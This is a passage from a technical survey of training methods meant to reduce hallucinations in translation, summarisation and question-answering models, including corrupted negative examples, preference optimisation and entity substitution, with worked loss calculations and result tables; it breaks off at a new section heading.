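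The later paper uses a different measure on the full test sets. The researchers add slight random noise to the numerical representations of the source words, 50 times over, and record how much the probability of the correct next word varies. Call this variance C_S. They do the same to the words already written, which gives C_T, and compute

source share = C_S / (C_S + C_T)

The combined transformations raised the share in all ten low-resource tasks, by between 4 and 10 percentage points. For English to Hebrew, it rose from 71.8% to 81.1%.

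However, translation quality did not closely follow the source share. Aligned replacement gave the best or joint best BLEU score of any single transformation in nine of the ten tasks, yet it lowered the source share in five of them. With the larger corpora, the Romanian-to-English system gained 1.6 BLEU points while its source share fell from 84.3% to 79.7%. So greater reliance on the source is probably only part of why the method works. Replacement may also help as conventional augmentation does, by showing the model words in new contexts.

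### Counting hallucinations when BLEU is low

Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues looked for natural hallucinations with a version of the 2018 adjusted BLEU test that inserted nothing into the source. They compared two systems on each test sentence and counted a translation as a hallucination if it scored below 10 out of 100 and the other system's translation scored at least 20 points higher. This excluded sentences on which both systems failed.

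On TED talks, such cases hardly occurred. On the other domains, the baseline often hallucinated where the augmented system didn't, and the reverse was much rarer. For example, the output for the German word for "expiry date" was "dr: why don't you think about this?", which is plainly a hallucination. But the threshold alone would flag more than 20% of test sentences, and one of the paper's own examples is a German translation of "To Select an Object" that clumsily repeats the right phrase but doesn't invent anything.

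Low BLEU can come from wrong word choices or broken grammar as well as from hallucination, so two systems with similar scores can hallucinate at very different rates. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2020) trained a neural system and an older statistical system on German and English medical text and tested both on four other domains. The average BLEU scores were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.8. One of the researchers judged 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had produced them, and counted a hallucination when a translation was inadequate but at least partly fluent. For example, the neural system translated "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about patients with kidney problems. The hallucination rate was 35% for the neural system and 4% for the statistical one.

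Improvements in BLEU can mislead in the same way. Müller and colleagues tried training a new model on an existing model's translations, which raised the out-of-domain BLEU score to 13.1 but left the hallucination rate at 33%. They also tried training the model to produce translations from which it could reconstruct the source, which raised the score only to 12.5 but cut the hallucination rate to 29%. The jump from 3.0 to 13.2 on IT text therefore doesn't show how many hallucinations disappeared.

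The later MaTiLDA analysis uses a better measure. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues replaced word overlap with LaBSE, which earlier research had found to separate hallucinations from merely poor translations. LaBSE represents sentences as vectors that lie close together when their meanings are similar, even across languages. With MaTiLDA, the whole distribution of similarity scores between outputs and their references shifted upwards, most clearly on unfamiliar domains. The shift also appeared in the systems with large training sets.

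Individual scores are still unreliable. For "artikel 16", a rival method produced "I was 16 years old", which scored 0.529. MaTiLDA translated a phrase that means "advice on correct administration" as "clues to the right use", which scored only 0.515. The researchers acknowledge that a hallucination can score fairly high and base their argument on the consistent shift. Their evidence makes a reduction in natural hallucinations likely, but they would need human labels to measure its size.

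### Targets that have nothing to do with the source

Wrong targets can also cause hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 German-English sentence pairs from TED talks, so that about 12% of the data was noise. They trained a separate model on each of four patterns of noise, tested each model on 21 source sentences, and checked the translations by hand. The table gives the German-to-English results, with each model's output for a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future.

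| Mismatched pairs | Result on the 21 sentences | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Every source and every target different | 7 hallucinations | "the us, in particular, is not alone" |
| Different sources that share 21 targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training target | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 outputs that repeat phrases in a loop | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades …" |
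| 21 fixed wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong targets reproduced | "that is what she said" |

A model without added noise produced no hallucinations on these sentences. The noisy models mostly hallucinated less often from English to German, but shared targets again led to copying, and sources with many targets again led to loops. The first two rows are more worrying because those models had never seen the 21 source sentences, whereas the models in the last two rows had been trained on them with wrong translations.

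Ordinary testing would have missed nearly all of this. On TED talks, the clean model scored 33.65 BLEU and three of the noisy models scored slightly higher. Only the model with shared targets did worse, at 33.26. A likely reason is that the mismatched pairs came from a different collection of texts. The model may have learned to distinguish the collections by style, translating talks properly but writing something unrelated when the source looked like the other collection.

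The errors can also spread, because developers often use one translation model to generate training data for another. Raunak and colleagues retranslated the TED corpus with their models and ran an automatic detector on the results. It flagged 41 suspicious pairs in the original corpus, 120 after the clean model retranslated it, and 688 after the model with shared targets did.

### Why one kind of disturbance helps and the other harms

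Reading the source helps a model predict a reversed translation but not an unrelated sentence, although both are wrong as English translations. The earlier split of the log-probability contains the term log [p(y | x) / p(y)], written here for the whole target. Its average over the data measures how much information the source gives about the target. Reversing every target leaves this average unchanged because the reversed sentence carries the same information. For randomly mismatched pairs the average is zero, so unless the model memorises individual examples, the loss is lowest when it ignores the source.

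The failures in the table fit this account fairly well. When many sources share a few targets, a stock sentence is a good guess for any source of that type. When one source has a thousand targets, the model cannot tell from the source which one to expect, so it falls back on common phrases and repeats them. The fixed wrong pairs are an exception because the source does determine the target, but only as an entry in a list of 21 that the model can memorise. Raunak and colleagues suggested related explanations in terms of the encoder and decoder but did not test them in detail.

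A disturbed target can therefore help if the model can largely work it out from the source and a marker keeps it separate from ordinary translation. Random swaps only partly meet the first condition, because the model can tell from the source which words belong in the sentence, but not where the swaps have put them. This may be why the best values of α for swapping in 2021 were low, between 0.1 and 0.4. With mismatched pairs, a marker might keep the unrelated sentences out of the normal output, but the model would still learn nothing from them about reading the source.

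### From translation systems to language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a large language model on marked, disturbed targets and measure whether it hallucinates less. The work that builds directly on this method is still in translation. Nguyen and colleagues measured only BLEU, and *Towards Cultural Bridge by Bahnaric-Vietnamese Translation Using Transfer Learning* (2025) applies the transformations to a pre-trained model that translates in the opposite direction.

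The most similar work on language models uses a graph puzzle. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) gave small models a star-shaped graph with several arms and asked for the arm that ends at a particular node. Only the first step, choosing the arm, is hard. Teacher forcing supplies the correct preceding node, so the model can find every later node by looking up one connection. The model learns this lookup but picks the arm at random.

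Hiding some of the earlier nodes during training, or replacing them with random ones, blocks the shortcut in much the same way as MaTiLDA's blanks. The models then learned to solve small graphs but struggled with larger ones. Frydenlund also found changes to the task that worked without blocking the shortcut. The experiment shows that the problem and a version of the solution also apply to the architecture of today's language models, but it involves no natural language or hallucination.

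The benefit may be small for large models. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues left large pre-trained translation models to future work, but they compared their baseline with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. After further training on the same low-resource data, NLLB scored an average of 7.4 BLEU points higher than the baseline when translating into the low-resource languages and 10.4 points higher in the other direction. MaTiLDA's average gain over that baseline was 2.1 points. Voita and colleagues had found that training on more data makes a model rely more on its source, so a model like NLLB may gain less from scrambled targets.

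## Corrupting correct outputs to show the model what to avoid

Unlike a scrambled target, a negative example has to be fluent and convincing. Researchers usually make one by introducing an error into a correct summary or translation. Most of this work concerns summarisation, where the errors are often in names and numbers. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* re-examined the 500 journalist-written summaries that Maynez and colleagues had checked, and found unsupported names in 36% of them and unsupported numbers or quantities in 18%.

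### Ways to spoil a summary

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier, FactCC, to judge whether a news article supports a summary sentence. They had no large set of labelled errors, so they made one by applying rules to sentences from articles. The rules swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed "not". The replacement names and numbers came from the same article. They also translated sentences into another language and back, and labelled the results as correct, so that the classifier would not treat every change of wording as an error.

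The rules are easy to apply but crude. One replaced the football coach Guy Luzon's name to produce "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because it drew replacements from a single pool of names for people, places and institutions. The rules are used to train error detectors, which may or may not catch real errors, and also to create negative examples for the systems that write the summaries.

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, wanted errors closer to those that summarisers make. Their annotators marked the errors in 600 summaries from BART and PEGASUS, two pre-trained models that the researchers had fine-tuned on news summaries. On BBC articles, 58.7% of BART's summaries contained an extrinsic error, meaning content that isn't in the article. Swapping in another name from the same article can't produce this kind of error. Cao and Wang therefore hid names in correct summaries and used BART to fill the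 gaps without giving it the article. A variant hid a related phrase as well. In another method, they gave a summariser the article and the correct summary up to a name, and it generated the rest.

They also collected negative examples without corrupting anything. They ran the summariser on its own training articles and kept the summaries in which it had given a low probability to the start of a name or number. This works because the model often gives low probabilities to details it invents. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which it had correctly added from background knowledge about the footballer Rooney.

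Later researchers asked a language model to write the errors. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, used one to replace the names in a correct summary with false values, then to paraphrase part of the summary and add unsupported information. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) uses a simpler prompt to produce data for a detector. The prompt contains a question and the right answer, with an instruction to write a hallucinated answer.

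The table applies these methods to a summary from CLIFF, 'A "rare" short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire is now recuperating well'. The added ending, "after her 12 days in care", is invented to give the methods a number and a pronoun to swap. The number, pronoun, negation and prompted versions are also invented, and the others come from CLIFF.

| Method | Corrupted version |
|---|---|
| Swap a name | … found emaciated in Bettisfield … |
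| Swap a number | … after her 30 days in care |
| Swap a pronoun | … after his 12 days in care |
| Negate | … is not now recuperating well … |
| Hide a name and refill | … found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire … |
| Hide a name and a related phrase, then refill | … found dead in London is now recuperating well … |
| Regenerate from a name onwards | … found emaciated in Nottinghamshire is now at a wildlife centre to recover |
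| Regenerate from a related phrase onwards | … found in the grounds of a former coal mine … |
| Keep the model's own low-confidence summary | An injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire … |
| Ask a model to write an error | … has returned to the wild after a public appeal raised £2,000 |

Some of these are poor negative examples. The sentence that describes the owl as dead and recuperating well contradicts itself, so a model can reject it without using the article. The sentence with the swapped name may well be true, because Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire and its name appears in the article.

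### A loss that separates good summaries from bad ones

CLIFF uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the network's internal representations of correct summaries together and pushes those of corrupted summaries away. For one article, it is

contrastive loss = −[1 / C(|P|, 2)] Σᵢ,ⱼ log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₖ)/τ) ]

P is the set of correct summaries, |P| is their number, and C(|P|, 2) is the number of pairs they can form. CLIFF gets a second correct summary by translating the reference summary into German and back. To compute hᵢ, the vector for summary i, CLIFF averages the decoder's final outputs over all the words and passes the average through a small extra network. The function sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. The temperature τ controls how much differences in similarity matter, and CLIFF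 sets it to 1. The outer sum covers every ordered pair of different correct summaries i and j. The inner sum covers every summary k, correct or corrupted, except i itself.

Suppose two correct summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and a corrupted one has a similarity of 0.8 to the first of them. The logarithmic term for the correct pair is −ln[e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.8)], about 0.64. If training lowers the corrupted summary's similarity to −0.5, the term falls to 0.22.

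This loss acts on the vectors and does not directly lower the probability of any word. Cao and Wang add it to the ordinary loss with equal weight. They compared it with unlikelihood training, which penalises each word of the corrupted summary by adding −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word. In the London example, unlikelihood training penalises "short-eared owl" as well as "London". With the same negative examples, the contrastive loss scored higher in 23 of 28 comparisons.

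The score was QuestEval, which generates questions from both the article and the summary and checks whether each text gives the expected answers to the other's questions. It correlated with the annotated errors better than the alternatives Cao and Wang tried, but only moderately (−0.43 with the error rate on BBC articles). The table compares the types of negative example on those articles, all with the contrastive loss.

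| Negative examples | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss only) | 33.09 | 32.50 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 32.64 |
| FactCC's rules | 33.15 | 32.96 |
| Swapped names | 33.30 | 33.09 |
| Refilled names | 33.32 | 33.09 |
| Refilled names and related phrases | 33.35 | 33.06 |
| Regenerated from a name | 33.15 | 33.09 |
| Regenerated from a related phrase | 33.22 | 33.16 |
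| The model's own low-confidence summaries | 33.35 | 33.21 |

The model's own doubtful summaries ranked first or tied for first as negative examples, but the differences were tiny. With PEGASUS on the other dataset, CNN and Daily Mail news stories, they did worse than every other type of negative example, though still better than using none. It's hard to draw a firm ranking from these results.

The human evaluation covers fewer types of negative example, as the judges rated no contrastive model trained on swapped, refilled or regenerated text. Three judges compared summaries from several models with those from ordinary training, on 100 articles per dataset. On BBC articles, the model trained against its own low-confidence summaries was more faithful in 31.3% of cases and less faithful in 7.0%. For the model that used other articles' summaries as negatives, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%.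 On CNN and Daily Mail stories the two models were practically equal, each more faithful in about 20% of cases and less faithful in 2.3%. This near tie counts somewhat against the idea that negative examples must be realistic, since another article's summary is about as unrealistic as a negative example can be. But the CNN and Daily Mail summaries stay closer to the article's wording, which may leave less room for improvement.

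### Repairing summaries after the model has written them

Researchers can also use corrupted summaries to train a second model that corrects the first one's output. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020), Cao, Dong and colleagues at McGill University corrupted 30% of the correct summaries in a news dataset by swapping a name, number, date or pronoun. In one summary, 100 sick people on a cruise ship became 95, a number that also appears in the article. The second model reads the article and the summary, corrupted or not, and learns to produce the original summary.

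The corrector repaired 62% of the artificial errors in the test set. It was then tested on 503 summaries from real systems, 62 of which contained errors. It changed 19 of those 62 and fixed 11 (18%), but it also introduced errors into five of the 441 good summaries, so the number of faulty summaries fell only from 62 to 56. The true gap between the repair rates for artificial and real errors may be even larger, because the artificial test required the corrector to restore the original exactly, while a person judged the real corrections more leniently.

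One summary wrongly listed 147 people, including 142 students, as in critical condition after an attack, when those were the numbers of dead. The corrector changed 147 to 19, the correct number of critically injured people, but left in the 142 students. It had been trained to replace one number with another, but fixing this error also required deleting a phrase.

The candidate-selection method of 2021, which swaps in names and numbers from the article, limits the repair to a choice. A classifier scores each possible version along with the original. The training data are correct summaries and copies with swapped names. Besides the usual classification loss, the classifier has a ranking term:

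ranking loss = max(0, s₋ − s₊ + γ)

Here s₊ is the score of the correct summary, s₋ is the score of the corrupted one, and γ is the margin by which s₊ should exceed s₋. With a margin of 0.2 and scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero when the gap between the scores is at least 0.2.

The method changed 13.3% of BART's summaries of BBC articles. Two experts judged 95 of the changed summaries and found that the share of faithful ones rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. Because the method left most summaries unchanged, this amounts to only about five percentage points across all of them. Extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, while intrinsic ones rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. The classifier can make serious errors when the article doesn't contain the right replacement. For example, one summary correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, but the article did not mention this,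 and the method changed it to 39.

*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) used a language model that fills gaps in text to generate errors, so its corrector was trained on a wider range of mistakes. The corrector improved factual consistency for nine summarisation models. But it often rewrote summaries that were already correct, so it works best after a separate detector has picked out the faulty ones.

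### Preference optimisation

A corrector adds a step every time the system runs. Preference optimisation changes the original model instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed a loss, known as DPO, for pairs of answers that people have ranked. A correct output and a corrupted one also form a ranked pair, and nobody has to label it. For one pair, the loss is

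DPO loss = −log σ( β log [πθ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [πθ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

In this formula, x is the source, y_w is the preferred output and y_l is the rejected one. The model in training assigns a whole output y the probability πθ(y | x), and a frozen copy of the model from before this training assigns it π_ref(y | x). The constant β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

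Take the Eiffel Tower example, with "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" as the preferred output and "1899" in the rejected one. Suppose the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, and β is 0.5. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. After some training the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.05. The bracket is now

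0.5 × ln(0.60/0.50) − 0.5 × ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.09 + 0.69 = 0.78

and the loss is −ln σ(0.78), about 0.38.

Suppose instead that the probabilities had fallen to 0.25 and 0.02. The bracket would be about 0.80 and the loss about 0.37, slightly lower than before, even though the correct answer would be half as likely. DPO rewards the gap between the two outputs but doesn't specify where the lost probability should go, and some of it may go to text that is worse than either.

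The same loss can use corrupted image descriptions, or answers that ignore a passage when it contradicts the model's memory. For summaries, Lakara and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They measured faithfulness as the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o judged the source to support. With the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, the type of corruption made a visible difference:

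| Rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Replaced names only | 0.71 |
| Replaced names, with heavy paraphrase and additions | 0.71 |
| Replaced names, with light paraphrase and additions | 0.77 |
| All of these | 0.74 |

Replacing names, the classic corruption, did not help on its own. Lakara and colleagues argue that heavily rewritten summaries differ from the correct ones in style, so the model can learn to prefer a style without becoming more faithful. DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank with model size, from 0.04 for the smallest model to 0.02 at 1.5 billion parameters and none at 3 or 7 billion. The largest model already scored 0.96 after ordinary fine-tuning, so it had little room to improve on this measure. Better corruptions might still have helped, since the researchers say they lacked the resources to use a larger model to write them.

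### Are artificial errors too easy?

The McGill corrector's drop from 62% to 18% is probably the clearest evidence that artificial errors differ from real ones. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) says that it is hard to simulate every type of error. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, add that errors vary between domains, so rules that suit news may not suit dialogue. They also object to using the reference summaries in standard datasets as the correct half of the pair. Readers now tend to prefer summaries by language models, so training a model to favour the reference may teach it to write worse summaries.

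However, harder negative examples are not always better. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to adjust the difficulty. It fine-tuned a model on half of the training data, then used it to generate an output for each source in the other half. At each token, with probability α, the original pre-trained model picks the token instead, based only on the words already written. The resulting errors resemble those of a model that ignores its source. The correct target and this corrupted output then form a DPO pair.

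When α was low, the corrupted outputs were nearly the same as what the model would normally write. The model couldn't widen the gap between the correct and corrupted outputs without making both less likely, as in the second version of the Eiffel Tower calculation, and it began to produce repetitive text. When α was high, the corrupted outputs had so little to do with the source that the model could already tell them from the correct ones, and the result was much the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The DPO formula explains this quite well, because a pair's weight in an update is proportional to σ(−z), where z is the bracketed term in the loss, so a pair that the model already separates widely has little influence. The best values of α were between 0.4 and 0.6.

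Duong and colleagues also reran the version of CLIFF with refilled names and related phrases on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives Llama-2-7B's AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports the summary.

| Training | BBC articles | Chat conversations | Medical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.3 | 80.7 | 46.9 |
| CLIFF | 57.5 | 81.3 | 45.6 |
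| SCOPE | 65.1 | 83.7 | 58.2 |

CLIFF's small gains from 2021 almost disappeared here, and on medical articles it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. But SCOPE differs from CLIFF in its loss as well as its negative examples, so we can't tell how much of SCOPE's improvement over CLIFF comes from better corruption. Five annotators also compared 125 pairs of sentences describing Wikipedia tables. They judged SCOPE's sentence more faithful in 40.0% of pairs and the sentence from the model with ordinary fine-tuning more faithful in 15.2%, with ties in the rest.

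SCOPE's summaries of BBC articles shared fewer words with the reference summaries, lowering the overlap score from 34.9 to 27.6. Some of the drop may be a good sign because most of those references contain hallucinations, although a lower score would normally suggest worse summaries.

### Learning from the model's own hallucinations

Instead of imitating real errors, researchers can collect them. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, did this for ALMA-7B-R, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained for translation. They had it translate between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic model rated how closely each translation matched the meaning of its source on a scale from 1 to 5, and they computed

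hallucination score = 1 − rating/5

An output counted as a hallucination if it scored 0.5 or more, which means a rating of 2.5 or less. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese and 87% of the German flagged translations they checked.

For each flagged sentence, the researchers generated 40 new translations with the same model and kept the one closest in meaning to the source, if it passed the detector. They used that translation as the preferred output and the hallucination as the rejected one. Hallucinations are rare in a good system, so this took a lot of computing. Ten million sentences produced only 673 hallucinations in German, and all five languages together produced about 16,600 pairs.

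They trained on the pairs with a variant of DPO called contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). Apart from a small adjustment for how much the two translations differ in quality, the loss is

CPO loss = −log σ( β log [πθ(y_w | x) / πθ(y_l | x)] ) − log πθ(y_w | x)

CPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. Its second term is the ordinary loss on the good translation, which guards against the weakness of DPO. In the Eiffel Tower example, the CPO loss is 0.76 for the outcome with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, and 1.64 for the outcome that halves the probability of the correct answer.

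On about half a million new sentences per language, the average hallucination rate fell by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. These sentences had not been altered, so the hallucinations were natural. For translation into Spanish, French and Italian, which were not target languages in the preference training, the average rate fell by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%, although French improved less than the others. Training on the hallucination pairs alone lowered general translation quality by one point, but mixing in ALMA's original preference data recovered most of that loss.

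Tang and colleagues then removed each half of the loss in turn. The table gives the number of hallucinations on their development set, which again had about half a million sentences.

| Training | Czech | German | Icelandic | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 47 | 384 | 186 | 2,178 |
| Good translations only | 216 | 124 | 441 | 127 | 931 |
| Preference term only | 10 | 5 | 72 | 83,836 | 174 |
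| Both | 7 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 73 |

The negative examples evidently matter, because training on the good translations alone made translation worse in three of the five languages. The preference term alone worked well in four languages but did very badly in Russian. The Russian result fits the worry that a loss based only on the gap between good and bad translations can push probability towards bad text.

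The 96% should be read with caution, though, because the detector that measured the improvement also chose the training pairs. A separate check for repeated phrases confirmed that hallucinations had fallen, but the researchers report no human count after training. When they lowered the threshold to 0.4, which also catches milder errors, the reduction was 75%. Between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetitive translations. So the method mainly fixed an obvious failure, and it might do less for a fluent translation with one wrong date.

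The translation study didn't test corrupted translations as negative examples, so it can't show that real hallucinations are more useful for training. Huang and colleagues didn't test corrupted summaries either. They had four language models summarise news and conversations, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported words in each summary. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, produced unfaithful summaries for 83% of conversations, but on average only 43% of the words in those summaries were unsupported. The researchers therefore penalised only the marked words, which avoids penalising "short-eared owl" along with "London".

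Unlikelihood training worked best of the three methods Huang and colleagues tried. It beat gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary loss and so minimises log p for each marked word. That value has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely word even less likely. The unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), approaches zero as the word becomes unlikely, which probably explains why Huang and colleagues found it more stable. Their baseline was fine-tuning on faithful summaries alone. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 trains the same model with the same loss on both corrupted references and its own detected hallucinations. The most direct comparison is therefore still CLIFF's from 2021, which found differences of a few tenths of a point.

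The best evidence from human counts of hallucinations after this kind of training comes from hospital notes. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write discharge instructions. A detector flagged unsupported content, and the model revised its draft until the detector found nothing more or the revisions reached a set limit. DPO then used the revised version as the preferred output and the first draft as the rejected one. Since the same model wrote both, they should differ little in style. The pair also does not depend on a human reference, which was an advantage here because ordinary fine-tuning on summaries by clinicians nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, from 29 to 57.

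After preference training, clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted 15 errors. Repeating the detection and revision whenever the system ran, without any training, left 22. Errors fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama model but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3, and a single clinician did the counting for both. These numbers are small, and the improvement was uneven. In the larger Llama's summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from eight to three, while statements that contradicted the notes stayed at eight. The detector used to create the training pairs matches medical concepts in the summary with those in the notes. A summary that mentions the right drug but contradicts the notes about it could go undetected, so the pairs may have contained few corrections of such contradictions.

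## Replacing a fact in both the source and the answer

Negative examples leave the source unchanged, so a model can still produce many correct targets from memory. Entity substitution replaces a fact in both the passage and the target, which makes the remembered answer wrong. Later researchers have drawn on the framework that Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues built in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021).

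They describe a training example as a question q, an answer a and a passage c that contains the answer. Substitution changes two of the three:

(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

Here a′ is the new answer, and c′ is the passage with every occurrence of the original answer a replaced by a′. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the United States declares war on Germany, and in the altered passage it declares war on Taiwan. The correct answer is now Taiwan, but the model still answered "Germany".

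### Four ways to choose the new answer

The framework uses a program that recognises named entities to keep only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. One of four policies then picks the replacement. The table shows each policy applied to the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", with a passage about gates guarded by Saint Peter. The researchers graded 80 to 100 examples per policy for fluency and correctness. Fluency is the share of examples in which the new answer fits the passage grammatically. Correctness is the share in which a person who read the altered passage picked out the intended answer.

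| Policy | Where the replacement comes from | New guardian of the gates | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
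| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | Not measured |

Substituting an alias creates no knowledge conflict, so it tests whether a harmless change of name changes the model's answer. Type swaps are deliberately absurd. The researchers used corpus substitution for their main tests and for training, although about one in six of the resulting passages wasn't fluent. Its correctness is better than its score suggests, because people found the expected answer in only 91% of the unaltered passages.

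### How often the old answer comes back

To measure reliance on parametric knowledge, Longpre and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage and asked them again with the altered one. If p_o is the share of cases in which the model returns the original answer, and p_s the share in which it gives the substitute, then

memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

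Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) quote one of the results in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*. A model returned the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the ratio of original answers to both kinds combined is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.47), or about 27%.

The memorisation ratio excludes the remaining 36% of answers, many of which are also hallucinations. In a sample of 40 such answers under corpus substitution, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, one altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird" (the real meaning is "the crazy chicken"). A model could therefore have a perfect memorisation ratio of zero while inventing new answers to 90% of questions, as long as it followed the passage for the rest.

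The main experiments used Google's T5 language model with two datasets. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages, and NewsQA has questions about news articles. The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. It returned the old answer in up to 20% of cases, compared with up to 75% for the model trained on NewsQA. Old answers appeared most often on questions that were in the training set or similar to those in it.

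The ratio was worse for larger models. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, it rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had occurred in training. On familiar questions, the model accepted famous people as substitutes more readily than obscure ones. When a word or name replaced a date or number, the model kept to the original answer at least 83% of the time. This is arguably sensible, since a passage that gives a person's name where a year belongs is probably faulty.

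The quality of the training passages had a large effect on memorisation. A search system supplied the passages, and many did not contain the answer. Training on passages without the answer rewards the model for answering from memory, as does adding irrelevant passages as noise. When Longpre and colleagues trained on lower-ranked search results, the memorisation ratio rose. Training on passages that people had marked as containing the answer kept it low, but such annotations are expensive.

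They also tried a model that can only select a stretch of text from the passage. As expected, its memorisation ratio was negligible. But it still selected the wrong text instead of the substitute on at least 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and this rose to 27% on NewsQA.

### Training on the substituted examples

For the training experiment, the researchers kept the whole Natural Questions training set with its retrieved passages and added a corpus-substituted copy of each example whose passage contained a replaceable answer. The copies amounted to 25% of the original set, so about one in five training examples was counterfactual. The table shows the results on unaltered passages before and after the copies were added. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match the expected one word for word.

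| Test questions | Memorisation ratio (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, new questions with familiar answers | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, new questions with unfamiliar answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The model nearly stopped returning old answers. It also became less accurate on its training questions, which makes sense if it had previously been reciting some of the answers from memory.

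The paper's headline claim is a gain of 4 to 7 percentage points on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training set. The larger gain is on Natural Questions itself, for questions whose answers never occurred in training. Only the 4.4-point gain on NewsQA comes from a different kind of text. The introduction describes the gains as F1, a score that gives credit for partial overlap, but the results are for exact match. The gains are still on unaltered passages, so they are better evidence of transfer than the fall in the memorisation ratio.

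That fall was measured on a test much like the training. The added examples all used corpus substitution, and the test evidently did too, since its starting ratio of 27.1% matches the 27% from the corpus-substitution experiment. The paper doesn't report how the trained model did on aliases, type swaps or replacements of varying popularity, or how many of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute. The claim that training reduced hallucination "to negligible levels" therefore applies only to remembered answers.

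The comparison also has a confound. Every added example has its answer in the passage, while many of the ordinary ones don't, so the mixture contains a larger share of answerable questions. Adding the same number of answerable examples with true facts might have produced some of the same benefit. The experiment didn't test this, but later results suggest that the concern is justified.

A smaller experiment hints that models can also memorise the replacements. In *Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained small add-on modules for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on corpus-style substitutions. On Natural Questions, the model gave the substitute answer for 90.8% of training examples but only about 64% of test examples. The gap did not appear on an easier dataset, where each context was a single sentence stating the answer.

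### "Amritsar, Illinois"

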